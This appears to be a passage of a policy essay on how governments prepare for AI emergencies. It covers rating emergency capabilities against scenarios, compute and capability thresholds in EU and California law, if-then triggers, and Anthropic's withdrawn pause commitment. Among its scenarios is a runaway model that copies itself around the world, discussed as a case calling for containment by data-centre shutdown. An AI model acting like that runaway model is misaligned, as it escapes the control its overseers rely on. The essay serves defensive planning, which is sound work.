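| AI and cyber attacks | Is the outcome intended? Is the AI in few hands or many? Does it act without human approval? |

Keeping only one scenario for each combination stops a team from filling its library with variations on the same disaster. When several scenarios fitted the same combination, the team chose the most severe. A full library would have 32 scenarios, but the grid the team describes has 28.

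A capability is a function applied to a target. "Contain" is a function and "deployment" is a target, so "contain × deployment" is a government's ability to cut off an AI system that people are already using. The team listed 65 such capabilities.

For each capability in each scenario, raters answer three yes-or-no questions, which the team calls gates. Does the scenario create a need for this capability? Could a competent government improvise it in time? Would the response fail without it because it has no substitute? Raters then score the capability from 1 to 3 on effectiveness and on externalities, meaning the harm that using it would do. An externalities score of 1 means that using it requires only money and effort from the state, and 3 means severe harm, such as damage that lasts for years.

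Timing affects these answers, because a shutdown on the first day may work when one a week later would not. Raters therefore divide the scenario into stages and score effectiveness at the earliest stage that meets three conditions: the need exists, a well-meaning government would know about it and agree to act, and the action could still reach its target. For the question about improvising, they allow the government more time, up to the last stage before delay makes the action less effective or more harmful.

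A government then picks a decision rule and counts the scenarios in which each capability satisfies it. Here E is effectiveness, X is externalities, and S is the scenario's severity, from 1 (a national emergency) to 3 (a threat to humanity's existence).

| Rule | A scenario counts if the capability... |
|---|---|
| No-regret | is needed, with E of at least 2 and X of at most 2 |
| Decisive-only | has E of 3 and X of at most 2 |
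| Do-no-harm | has E of at least 2 and X of 1 |
| Load-bearing | has no substitute and E of at least 2 |
| Worst-case | has no substitute and E of at least 2, in a scenario with S of 3 |

The team keeps the ratings separate rather than adding them into one score, so that high effectiveness cannot hide severe harm. Officials can also change the rule without redoing the ratings.

### What the pilot found

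The team has so far rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and describes the results as illustrative. Two kinds of coordination, mobilising institutions at home and acting jointly with other countries, ranked at or near the top under most rules. If that held up with more raters, a government could begin work on coordination before deciding how much risk to accept.

The order changed under the decisive-only rule. Mobilising institutions met the rule in 4 per cent of scenarios, while "contain × deployment" met it in 32 per cent, the highest share. Coordination seems to help in most emergencies but rarely to end them.

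The ratings suggest that, for 12 of the 13 capabilities, governments would generally have to prepare in advance. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was widest for loss of control, at 62 per cent, and narrowest for cyber attacks, at 36 per cent. Existing institutions handle some of the work in cyber and biological emergencies.

One loss-of-control scenario required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them, so a government with 11 might still fail. A scenario about winning the race to AGI had no indispensable capability, which suggests that either the list is missing something or an emergency response is the wrong way to address that problem.

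### A matrix small enough to check by hand

The difference between the rules is easier to see in a smaller grid. Suppose a government considers four scenarios: criminals use AI agents to shut down hospitals, terrorists use AI to engineer a pandemic, a runaway model copies itself around the world, and a small group uses AI to take permanent control of a major state.

It also considers four capabilities: mobilising institutions by putting one department in charge, restoring hospital services from backups, inspecting developers' models, and containing computing power by ordering data centres to shut down machines.

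In each cell below, the first number is effectiveness and the second is externalities. N means there is no substitute, and a dash means the capability is not needed. All the ratings are invented.

| Capability | Hospital attack (S = 1) | Engineered pandemic (S = 2) | Runaway model (S = 3) | Seizure of power (S = 3) | No-regret count | Worst-case count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobilise institutions | 2, 1 | 2, 1, N | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 4 | 0 |
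| Restore hospital services | 3, 1, N | 2, 1 | 1, 1 | – | 2 | 0 |
| Inspect developers' models | – | 2, 1 | 2, 1, N | 1, 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Contain computing power | 1, 2 | – | 3, 3, N | 2, 2, N | 1 | 2 |

The government would start by mobilising institutions under the no-regret rule, since this helps in all four scenarios, and would leave containment until last. Under the worst-case rule, it would start with containment. Mobilising institutions scores zero under that rule because departments could still act separately, though less well, in both of the most severe scenarios.

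Most of the disagreement comes from the ratings for the runaway model. Shutting down data centres is the most effective response, but it would cut off businesses and hospitals that had nothing to do with the model. That harm disqualifies it under the no-regret rule. The worst-case rule sets no limit on harm to others, so a government using it should separately decide how much harm it would accept and who could authorise it.

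A few different ratings could easily reorder the worst-case results, because only seven scenarios in the pilot had a severity of 3. If a second rater decided that nothing could replace a lead department in the runaway scenario, mobilising institutions would rise to 1 on the worst-case count and tie with inspection. The results also depend on the definition of "worst". Mengesha and colleagues also give a looser version of the rule that includes global catastrophes with a severity of 2, and under that version mobilisation would gain a point from the pandemic.

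### Who chose the scenarios

Because every scenario counts equally, the result depends heavily on which scenarios are chosen. After the attacks of September 2001, for example, the United States government wrote 15 national planning scenarios, and 12 of them concerned terrorism. The other three were an earthquake, a hurricane and an influenza pandemic. Under a simple count, a capability that helped only against terrorists could score 12 out of 15, while one that helped only in natural disasters could score at most 3, even though hurricanes are far more common in the country than terrorist attacks with nerve agents.

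Mengesha and colleagues say this skewed the list of capabilities the government derived from the scenarios, but the record is more mixed. Officials identified over 1,600 tasks, reduced them to about 300 critical ones and grouped these into 36 capabilities. GAO's *Homeland Security* (2005), a report by Congress's audit office, found that 30 of the 36 served all types of emergency. Search and rescue, for example, is much the same after a bomb as after an earthquake. The bias was clearest in prevention, where every capability concerned terrorism.

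Most of the grant money also went to preparing for terrorism, but the scenarios were not the only cause, because laws and presidential directives required that emphasis. GAO was also concerned that the government had not ranked the scenarios by risk and that it was unclear how officials would decide which gaps to pay for. An unweighted grid of AI scenarios also leaves it unclear which preparations to fund.

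A good list of scenarios does not guarantee a good response. Hurricane Katrina struck 18 days after GAO released its report. A major hurricane was one of the 15 scenarios, but the federal response was slow and disorganised.

The AI library has its own bias towards severe scenarios, since all four of its classes are severe and the team preferred the more severe scenario whenever several fitted. The team goes too far in concluding that the resulting demands are "no-regret" under the UK government's own uncertainty. It reports that every scenario is possible in at least two of the government's five futures for 2030, but Slow Burn, the future in which AI progress stalls, rules out most of them. Some of these preparations could therefore sit unused for years. Governments may still want them, but they should consider how much they would waste if the preparations weren't needed.

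### Other reasons for doubt

The same four people built the library and rated the capabilities, so their assumptions could have influenced both. They also had to guess how well governments would carry out actions that no government has tried.

Coordination may have done well partly because of its wording. "Mobilise institutions" is broad enough to fit almost any emergency, while "contain × deployment" fits only some. The rating instructions also favour coordination, because they tell raters to assume that whatever a capability hands its work to already exists. A lead department therefore gets credit for directing teams that the government may not have. In a loss-of-control emergency that needs 12 capabilities, a lead department with no teams to direct would achieve very little.

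The ratings do not include financial cost. A £1 million contact list and a £5 billion emergency data centre could both score 1 for externalities, since neither harms anyone outside government. The grid also does not show what a country already has. A government that spent according to the ranking alone might buy something it already owns or cannot afford.

More raters would help most. The full grid has 1,820 cells (65 × 28), and each can require five judgements, so three raters scoring every cell could have to make over 27,000 judgements in total. Mengesha and colleagues suggest dividing the cells among experts, with some overlap to measure agreement, and asking one person to write the reasons and another to turn them into scores. Language models could do some of the scoring once researchers have checked them against experts. The raters should include hospital managers and cloud engineers,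 who know what a shutdown would break.

Two further checks would take little effort. The team could remove each threat class in turn and see whether the ranking changes. It could also ask a second group to choose different axes and build its own library. If coordination still came first, the finding would be much more convincing. To test individual ratings, a government could run the same role-play with and without a capability and compare the outcomes.

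### Spending a budget now

A budget holder can already use the grid as a checklist without trusting the pilot's ranking. Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead institution for each type of AI crisis and checking which contacts the government has with developers, suppliers and allied regulators. Neither step needs much new money. They cite Chatham House's finding that governments built such networks during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and Covid-19, but needed to have them in place beforehand.

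Sarma and colleagues reach a similar list by argument instead of ratings. They consider testing, monitoring and technical staff useful on any timeline, and they add forums for international coordination. They separate these investments from policies that depend on a particular timeline, such as strict safety requirements in the near term.

The UK could do this work by adding a few AI scenarios, including a mild one, to its next assessment of emergency response capabilities. The Cabinet Office's *UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) reports that officials assessed all 23 of these capabilities this year and, for the first time, set up a team to challenge the results. Someone would have to be put in charge of the AI scenarios, because Mengesha and colleagues found that no body was responsible for working out which AI capabilities departments collectively need.

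Suppose the government in the small matrix has £30 million. Mobilising institutions would cost £2 million, restoring hospital services £20 million, inspecting models £15 million and containing computing power £12 million. Under the worst-case rule, the government could buy containment, inspection and mobilisation for £29 million, but hospitals would be no better able to recover from an attack. Under the no-regret rule, it could buy mobilisation and hospital recovery for £22 million and have £8 million left.

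I would be wary of either rule on its own, and the Dutch example suggests a compromise.

It could spend the remaining £8 million on the slowest parts of inspection and containment, such as recruiting the first inspectors, drafting the power to order a shutdown and agreeing with data centres how they would carry one out. These steps keep the option of full inspection and containment open for a fraction of the full cost. A new shutdown power could take three years to become law, so drafting should start well before the government knows whether it will need the rest.

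## Writing rules for capabilities that do not yet exist

A law that lets officials shut down data centres has to describe the danger years before anyone has seen the model that poses it. British lawmakers had a similar task in 1990, when they wrote rules for research on human embryos.

### An embryo without fertilisation

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 made it a crime to create or keep a human embryo outside the body without a licence from a new regulator. It defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete". To prevent cloning, it also barred the regulator from licensing scientists to replace the nucleus of an embryo's cell with one taken from a person or another embryo.

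In 1996 scientists in Scotland cloned Dolly the sheep by a different method, putting the nucleus of an adult cell into an egg. Progress Educational Trust's *never mind the law on cloning* points out that the British ban did not cover this method, because it mentioned embryos and not eggs. The Act's definition of an embryo also seemed to exclude embryos made this way, since the method involves no fertilisation. Read literally, the Act left cloned human embryos unregulated.

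The Pro-Life Alliance, which opposed embryo research, asked the courts to confirm that reading. A High Court judge did so on 15 November 2001 in *Regina (on the Application of Bruno Quintavalle on Behalf of Pro-Life Alliance)*. Parliament responded within days with an emergency bill. Hansard's *HL Deb 26 November 2001 vol 629 cc106-30* (2001) records peers suspending their rule against taking two stages of a bill on the same day before considering it. By early December it was a crime to place in a woman any embryo created "otherwise than by fertilisation". Research on cloned embryos was still not covered by the law until the Court of Appeal reversed the judge's decision in January 2002.

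The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, upheld the reversal in March 2003. The legal scholar Emily Jackson explains its reasoning in Progress Educational Trust's *interpreting the house of lords decision on cloning*. The Lords asked what purpose the words about fertilisation served, because judges may not rewrite a statute or guess what Parliament would have wanted had it foreseen cloning. In 1990 nobody thought an embryo could exist without fertilisation, so Parliament could not have meant to exclude embryos created without it. The phrase only fixed the moment at which regulation begins. This reading has some support in Hansard's *HL Deb 06 March 1990 vol 516 cc1053-115* (1990), which records that the Lord Chancellor introduced the phrase after a debate about the period that follows the mixing of egg and sperm.

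In *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle*, Lord Steyn said that courts should generally treat Acts as "always speaking" and apply them to present-day conditions. A critic complained in Progress Educational Trust's *shoddy judgement from law lords* that this would let the Act cover whatever embryologists devised next, such as an embryo made from two eggs. Jackson, who was a member of the regulator, welcomed the result but expected that the Act's old wording could not be stretched forever. In 2008 Parliament rewrote the definition of an embryo. It dropped the fertilisation condition, covered any process capable of producing an embryo, and let ministers extend the definition by regulation as science develops.

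The definition survived because its core was what lawmakers cared about, a live human embryo, while the ban specified only a method. An AI law should likewise describe the ability or harm that worries its drafters, without specifying how a developer might produce it.

Avoiding references to specific techniques is not enough. The European Commission did that in 2021 and still missed general-purpose models, because it relied on another incidental feature, the seller's intended use. The final AI Act may rest on a similar assumption, that dangerous models will be put on the market. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Code of Practice does not cover models used only inside a company, because the Act regulates models placed on the EU market. Parts of the Code can be read more broadly, but a drafter who made that assumption would not have expected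 the attack on Hugging Face, which began in an internal test.

The Code also tries to build in the Lords' approach in advance, with a recital that asks signatories to interpret the safety chapter by its purpose because AI develops so quickly. This should help when a company and the AI Office both want to make the Code work, but it would help less if the Commission wanted to fine a company for breaking a rule that the company could not have found in the text.

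### Five drafting choices

Most laws on fast-changing technology combine several of the approaches below.

| Approach | Example | What speaks for it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | Duties begin at 10²⁵ training operations | A company knows before training whether the law covers its model | It measures an ingredient of the danger, and it ages |
| Capability threshold | Duties begin when a model can attack a test network unaided | It follows the danger itself | Someone has to design and run a reliable test |
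| Broad duty | Developers must assess and reduce large-scale risks | It covers surprises | Nobody knows exactly what it requires until a regulator or court decides |
| Delegated power | A regulator may change the number | It is quicker than a new law | The regulator may never use it, or may use it too freely |
| Expiry or review clause | The law lapses after two years unless parliament renews it | It forces a second look | Renewal becomes a formality, or a useful rule lapses in a political quarrel |

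Broad duties work best with more detailed guidance. The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observes that it's unclear what this means in practice. The Code supplies the detail, and experts can revise it without amending the Act.

The value of an expiry clause depends on the quality of the debate it requires. The UK's Coronavirus Act 2020 was due to lapse after two years, and the House of Commons had to vote every six months on whether to keep its temporary powers. At the first vote, in September 2020, MPs had about 90 minutes for debate. An AI law with an expiry clause should also require an independent report some weeks before the vote, so that members can discuss its findings.

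### The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations

Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. An operation is a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb estimates the total from the model's size and its training text:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and D is the number of tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. With 120 billion parameters, it would need 1.08 × 10²⁵ and exceed the threshold. The method's main advantage is that a developer can do this calculation before renting any chips.

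The Act uses a compute threshold to identify models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones, because capabilities are harder to measure. The threshold was a reasonable substitute at first. As of July 2024, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a developer had officially reported crossing it for one model available in the EU, and outside estimates put a few more above it, including GPT-4.

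By April 2025 about 30 public models were above the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects 165 by the end of 2028, with a 90 per cent interval of 103 to 306. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter therefore warned in July 2025 that the threshold might soon stop picking out the most advanced models. They had written the chapter for 5 to 15 companies. The projection doesn't show how many companies the rules would reach, because one company can have many models, but a threshold that 165 models exceed would no longer identify the companies at the frontier.

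Raising the threshold would help only for a while. If the computing power used for the largest models keeps growing four- to sixfold a year, it will grow tenfold every 15 to 20 months. The same projection puts 81 models above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028.

The Code eases the problem for companies with several models. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer that trains a large, a medium and a small model together. If the developer can show that the largest model is safe, and it applies similar safeguards to the other two, it has little extra to do for them.

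Dangerous models can also fall below the threshold. Patel and Han found that better data reduced the compute needed for training 12-fold. If that held for large models, a developer could use fewer than 10²⁴ operations to match an older model trained with 10²⁵.

Computing power spent after training weakens the threshold further, because it does not count towards the training total. If a hypothetical model found a serious flaw in a piece of software in 1 per cent of its attempts, an attacker who ran it 300 times would have a 95 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), and could check each answer by trying it. Running a model repeatedly is common, and reasoning models also spend extra computing power on each answer.

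The EU's rules partly account for what happens after a model's first training run. Out-Law News reports that a business modifying someone else's model becomes responsible for it as a systemic-risk model if the changes use more than a third of 10²⁵ operations. When the AI Office set this rule, it assumed that no existing modification was that large. The Code also lets developers cite the computing power available for answering questions as a reason to run extra tests. These tests apply only to models the rules already cover, so they don't reach a model trained with little computing power that becomes dangerous when someone runs it thousands of times.

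### The powers to change it

The Commission can correct the threshold without a new law. Under Article 51, it must amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within a few months. It can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, and a developer can argue that a model above the threshold poses no such risk. In the statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs wanted a quick and reliable procedure for such arguments, and thresholds based on something other than computing power.

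In February 2026, the Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026), which drew on the same internal document, reported that the Commission had put aside other tasks, including the criteria for naming models individually. This was an awkward combination, because those criteria are the best remedy for a small but dangerous model. By April, outside experts and EU governments had asked for a new threshold, but the Commission had not committed to one, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). The Commission appears to have announced no change since.

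Slow procedure cannot be the whole explanation. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council adopted the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act itself, less than eight months after the Commission proposed the Omnibus. Yet 17 months have passed since the chairs warned about a number that the Commission can change by delegated act. Delegation speeds up a change once officials decide to make it, but they may still prefer to leave a contested number alone.

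California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must assess whether the law's main definitions still fit the technology and recommend changes, which only the legislature can make. In the EU, the Commission can update the threshold itself but has no fixed date for doing so. A new law could easily combine a scheduled review with the power to make the update.

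A drafter could also replace the fixed number with a relative one, such as a tenth the size of the largest training run to date. That threshold would stay near the frontier without amendments to the law. But developers keep the size of their largest runs secret, so a company could not be sure whether the law covered it unless a regulator collected the figures and published the current threshold.

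### If-then commitments and triggers

Under an if-then commitment, a developer or government agrees in advance to take a certain measure if a model shows a certain ability, so nobody has to predict when the ability will appear. Mengesha and colleagues compare the tests in such a scheme to tripwires. They add that, well before a model reaches the threshold, a state needs to know who will act and with what authority, money and expertise.

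Timing still matters, because the ability keeps growing while the government puts a safeguard in place. The trigger has to be lower than the dangerous level by as much as the ability will grow in that time. Suppose a ministry thinks models become dangerous when they can complete 160-hour tasks, and its safeguard takes a year to put in place. The trigger should be about 16 hours at the recent growth rate of METR's time horizon, and about 49 hours at the slower long-run rate. The best public models are at 27 hours, so the ministry is either already late or has some months left, depending on which rate continues.

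Sarma and colleagues suggest watching for AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks, and for AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. Either would be a trigger for revising plans that assume slow progress.

The research trigger is hard to apply because different measures can support different conclusions. OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday would put AI's share at 76 per cent, well past the trigger. But an official could argue that the trigger has not been reached, because OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of two-to-four-hour tasks without help. Anyone who adopts this trigger should therefore decide which measure to use, and who will calculate it, when they set the percentage.

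Sarma and colleagues intend their triggers to start a reassessment and warn against tripwires that set off an automatic response. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and reached near-perfect scores on tests designed to stay difficult for years, but no single result changed policy dramatically. Experts argued about what each result meant, and the right response depended on circumstances that nobody could have specified beforehand.

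Their caution makes sense for drastic measures, such as a licensing law or a shutdown, but goes too far for minor ones. If a trigger automatically starts an inspection, or a meeting of the relevant departments within a week, a false alarm wastes a few days. Requiring officials to agree first on whether the result is significant would lead to the argument that the trigger was supposed to prevent.

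### Checking whether a model has crossed a threshold

Inspectors can check whether a developer has crossed a computing threshold much as they would check a factory's output. Ten thousand chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and working at 40 per cent of capacity, take about 29 days to perform 10²⁵ operations. A developer that says it stayed below the threshold should have electricity bills and rental records consistent with that claim.

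Capabilities are harder to check. Mengesha and colleagues note that outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a model has crossed a developer's threshold. The EU's Code requires companies to define their levels in advance, but they still choose how much risk is acceptable. CSET points out that defining the levels early keeps companies from relaxing their standards just before a release.

In aviation, a regulator makes that choice. AI Frontiers cites the US rule that catastrophic failures must occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flying. Aviation regulators can base a figure like that on decades of flights and component tests. Nobody has a comparable record for AI-enabled attacks, so a government that copied the rule would have a precise number it could not test.

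In November a group of civil society organisations, researchers and members of the European Parliament complained to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. Their letter (summarised by Uuk) asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. The Commission has had the legal powers since August, including one to restrict a model's access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had only 36 staff just before those powers began. The chairs had supported a safety unit of 100 and wanted the Commission to recruit as the UK's AI Security Institute does, by offering higher pay and approaching candidates directly.

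With so few inspectors, it makes sense to use both kinds of threshold. Computing power is easy to check, so regulators can use it to choose which models to examine more closely, along with any that the scientific panel picks out. They can then use capability tests to determine which safeguards the developer needs. The law should also specify what happens when a test is inconclusive. A developer that has to show its model is below the threshold has a reason to pay for better tests, whereas it benefits from inconclusive ones if the regulator has to show that the model is above it.

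### Anthropic's promise to pause

The best-known voluntary if-then commitment lasted less than two and a half years. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy under which it would pause training if its models' abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it withdrew its commitment to pause unilaterally.

The company mainly argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. It also said that its tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that no single company could achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone.

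The argument about rivals may well be right, but it applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic already had rivals. Keeping the promise had since become a greater competitive disadvantage. When the length of task that models could complete was doubling every seven months, a developer that paused for six months would have fallen behind by a factor of 1.8. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, it would fall behind by a factor of 3.2. Mengesha and colleagues observe that commercial pressure tends to defeat voluntary restraint when nobody verifies or enforces it, and here the pressure grew as the models approached the abilities for which Anthropic had made the promise.

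In Anthropic's defence, it changed the policy openly, and a company should be able to correct a threshold that its tests cannot measure. But it could have corrected the threshold and kept the consequence of crossing it. A ministry should treat a voluntary commitment as a statement of the company's current intentions, not as part of the ministry's own preparations.

Seven months later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wanted outside evaluators and an exemption from competition law so that developers could coordinate on safety. Constantin remarks that Europe had put much of this into law in August 2025. A binding rule answers the objection about pausing alone, at least among companies that need access to the same market, but it does not make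 measurement any less difficult.

### The case against adaptive rules

Companies need to know the rules before they commit money. A developer may plan a training run a year ahead, and a threshold that changes in the meantime can make the project unlawful. The chairs therefore proposed reviewing the Code regularly, such as every two years, and allowing immediate changes only in very rare emergencies. But at the recent rate, METR's time horizon would grow about 100-fold in two years. Reviews every six months on fixed dates would be a better compromise if each change applied only to training runs that began afterwards.

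Adaptive rules also move decisions away from elected politicians. The Parliament and the Council can block a delegated act but not amend it. British judges have been fairly accepting of this shift. In a later case about embryo testing, the House of Lords held that the regulator existed to make informed and relatively quick judgements as new techniques appeared, according to Progress Educational Trust's *what the house of lords hashmi ruling really means*. Parliament still kept the ban on reproductive cloning in a separate Act.

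A government could divide a shutdown power in the same way. Parliament would decide which harms justify a shutdown, who signs the order, how long it lasts and who pays compensation. The regulator would choose and revise the tests and trigger levels. If a minister could also redefine the harms, the power might eventually be used to shut down a data centre only because it hosted an opposition newspaper.

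Regulatory capture is the hardest objection to answer. Developers know more about the technology than anyone else, and they can afford to send people to every consultation. A threshold revised every six months would give them two chances a year to influence it, while a fixed law is argued over only once. They already lobby hard. AI Frontiers mentions a letter in which 46 chief executives asked the EU for a two-year pause in its duties for general-purpose models. Publishing the evidence and advice behind every change would help, because outsiders could then see whether a threshold had changed because of the technology or because of lobbying. But a regulator with too few experts of its own would still depend on the companies.

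### Who keeps the rules current

A review clause depends on somebody noticing when a rule has gone out of date. The Code's chairs complained that this was "nobody's job" at the AI Office, and wanted the proposed foresight unit to hire people with a strong record of technical work on frontier AI. The Office has since begun part of the work with its November review of technological developments. Uuk does not say whether a permanent team prepared the review or whether it led to any change in the rules.

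In the defence authorisation act for 2026, the US Congress ordered the Department of Defense to set up a temporary AI Futures Steering Committee by April 2026. The committee is to study AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including AGI, assess what rival countries are doing, and propose policies for adopting and controlling such systems. Its report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027, so outsiders have little to judge it by yet. The committee is to close at the end of 2027, a sensible limit for a single study, although the work will still need doing in 2028.

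A permanent unit could start by listing the assumptions behind each rule and checking them every few months. For the AI Act, the list would include the assumptions that the number of operations used to train a model tracks its ability and that dangerous models go on sale. The unit would also need the right to put a faulty rule before ministers and get an answer by a set date. British officials had known about Dolly since early 1997, but they assumed that the 1990 Act already covered human cloning until a hostile lawsuit made them check more than four years later.
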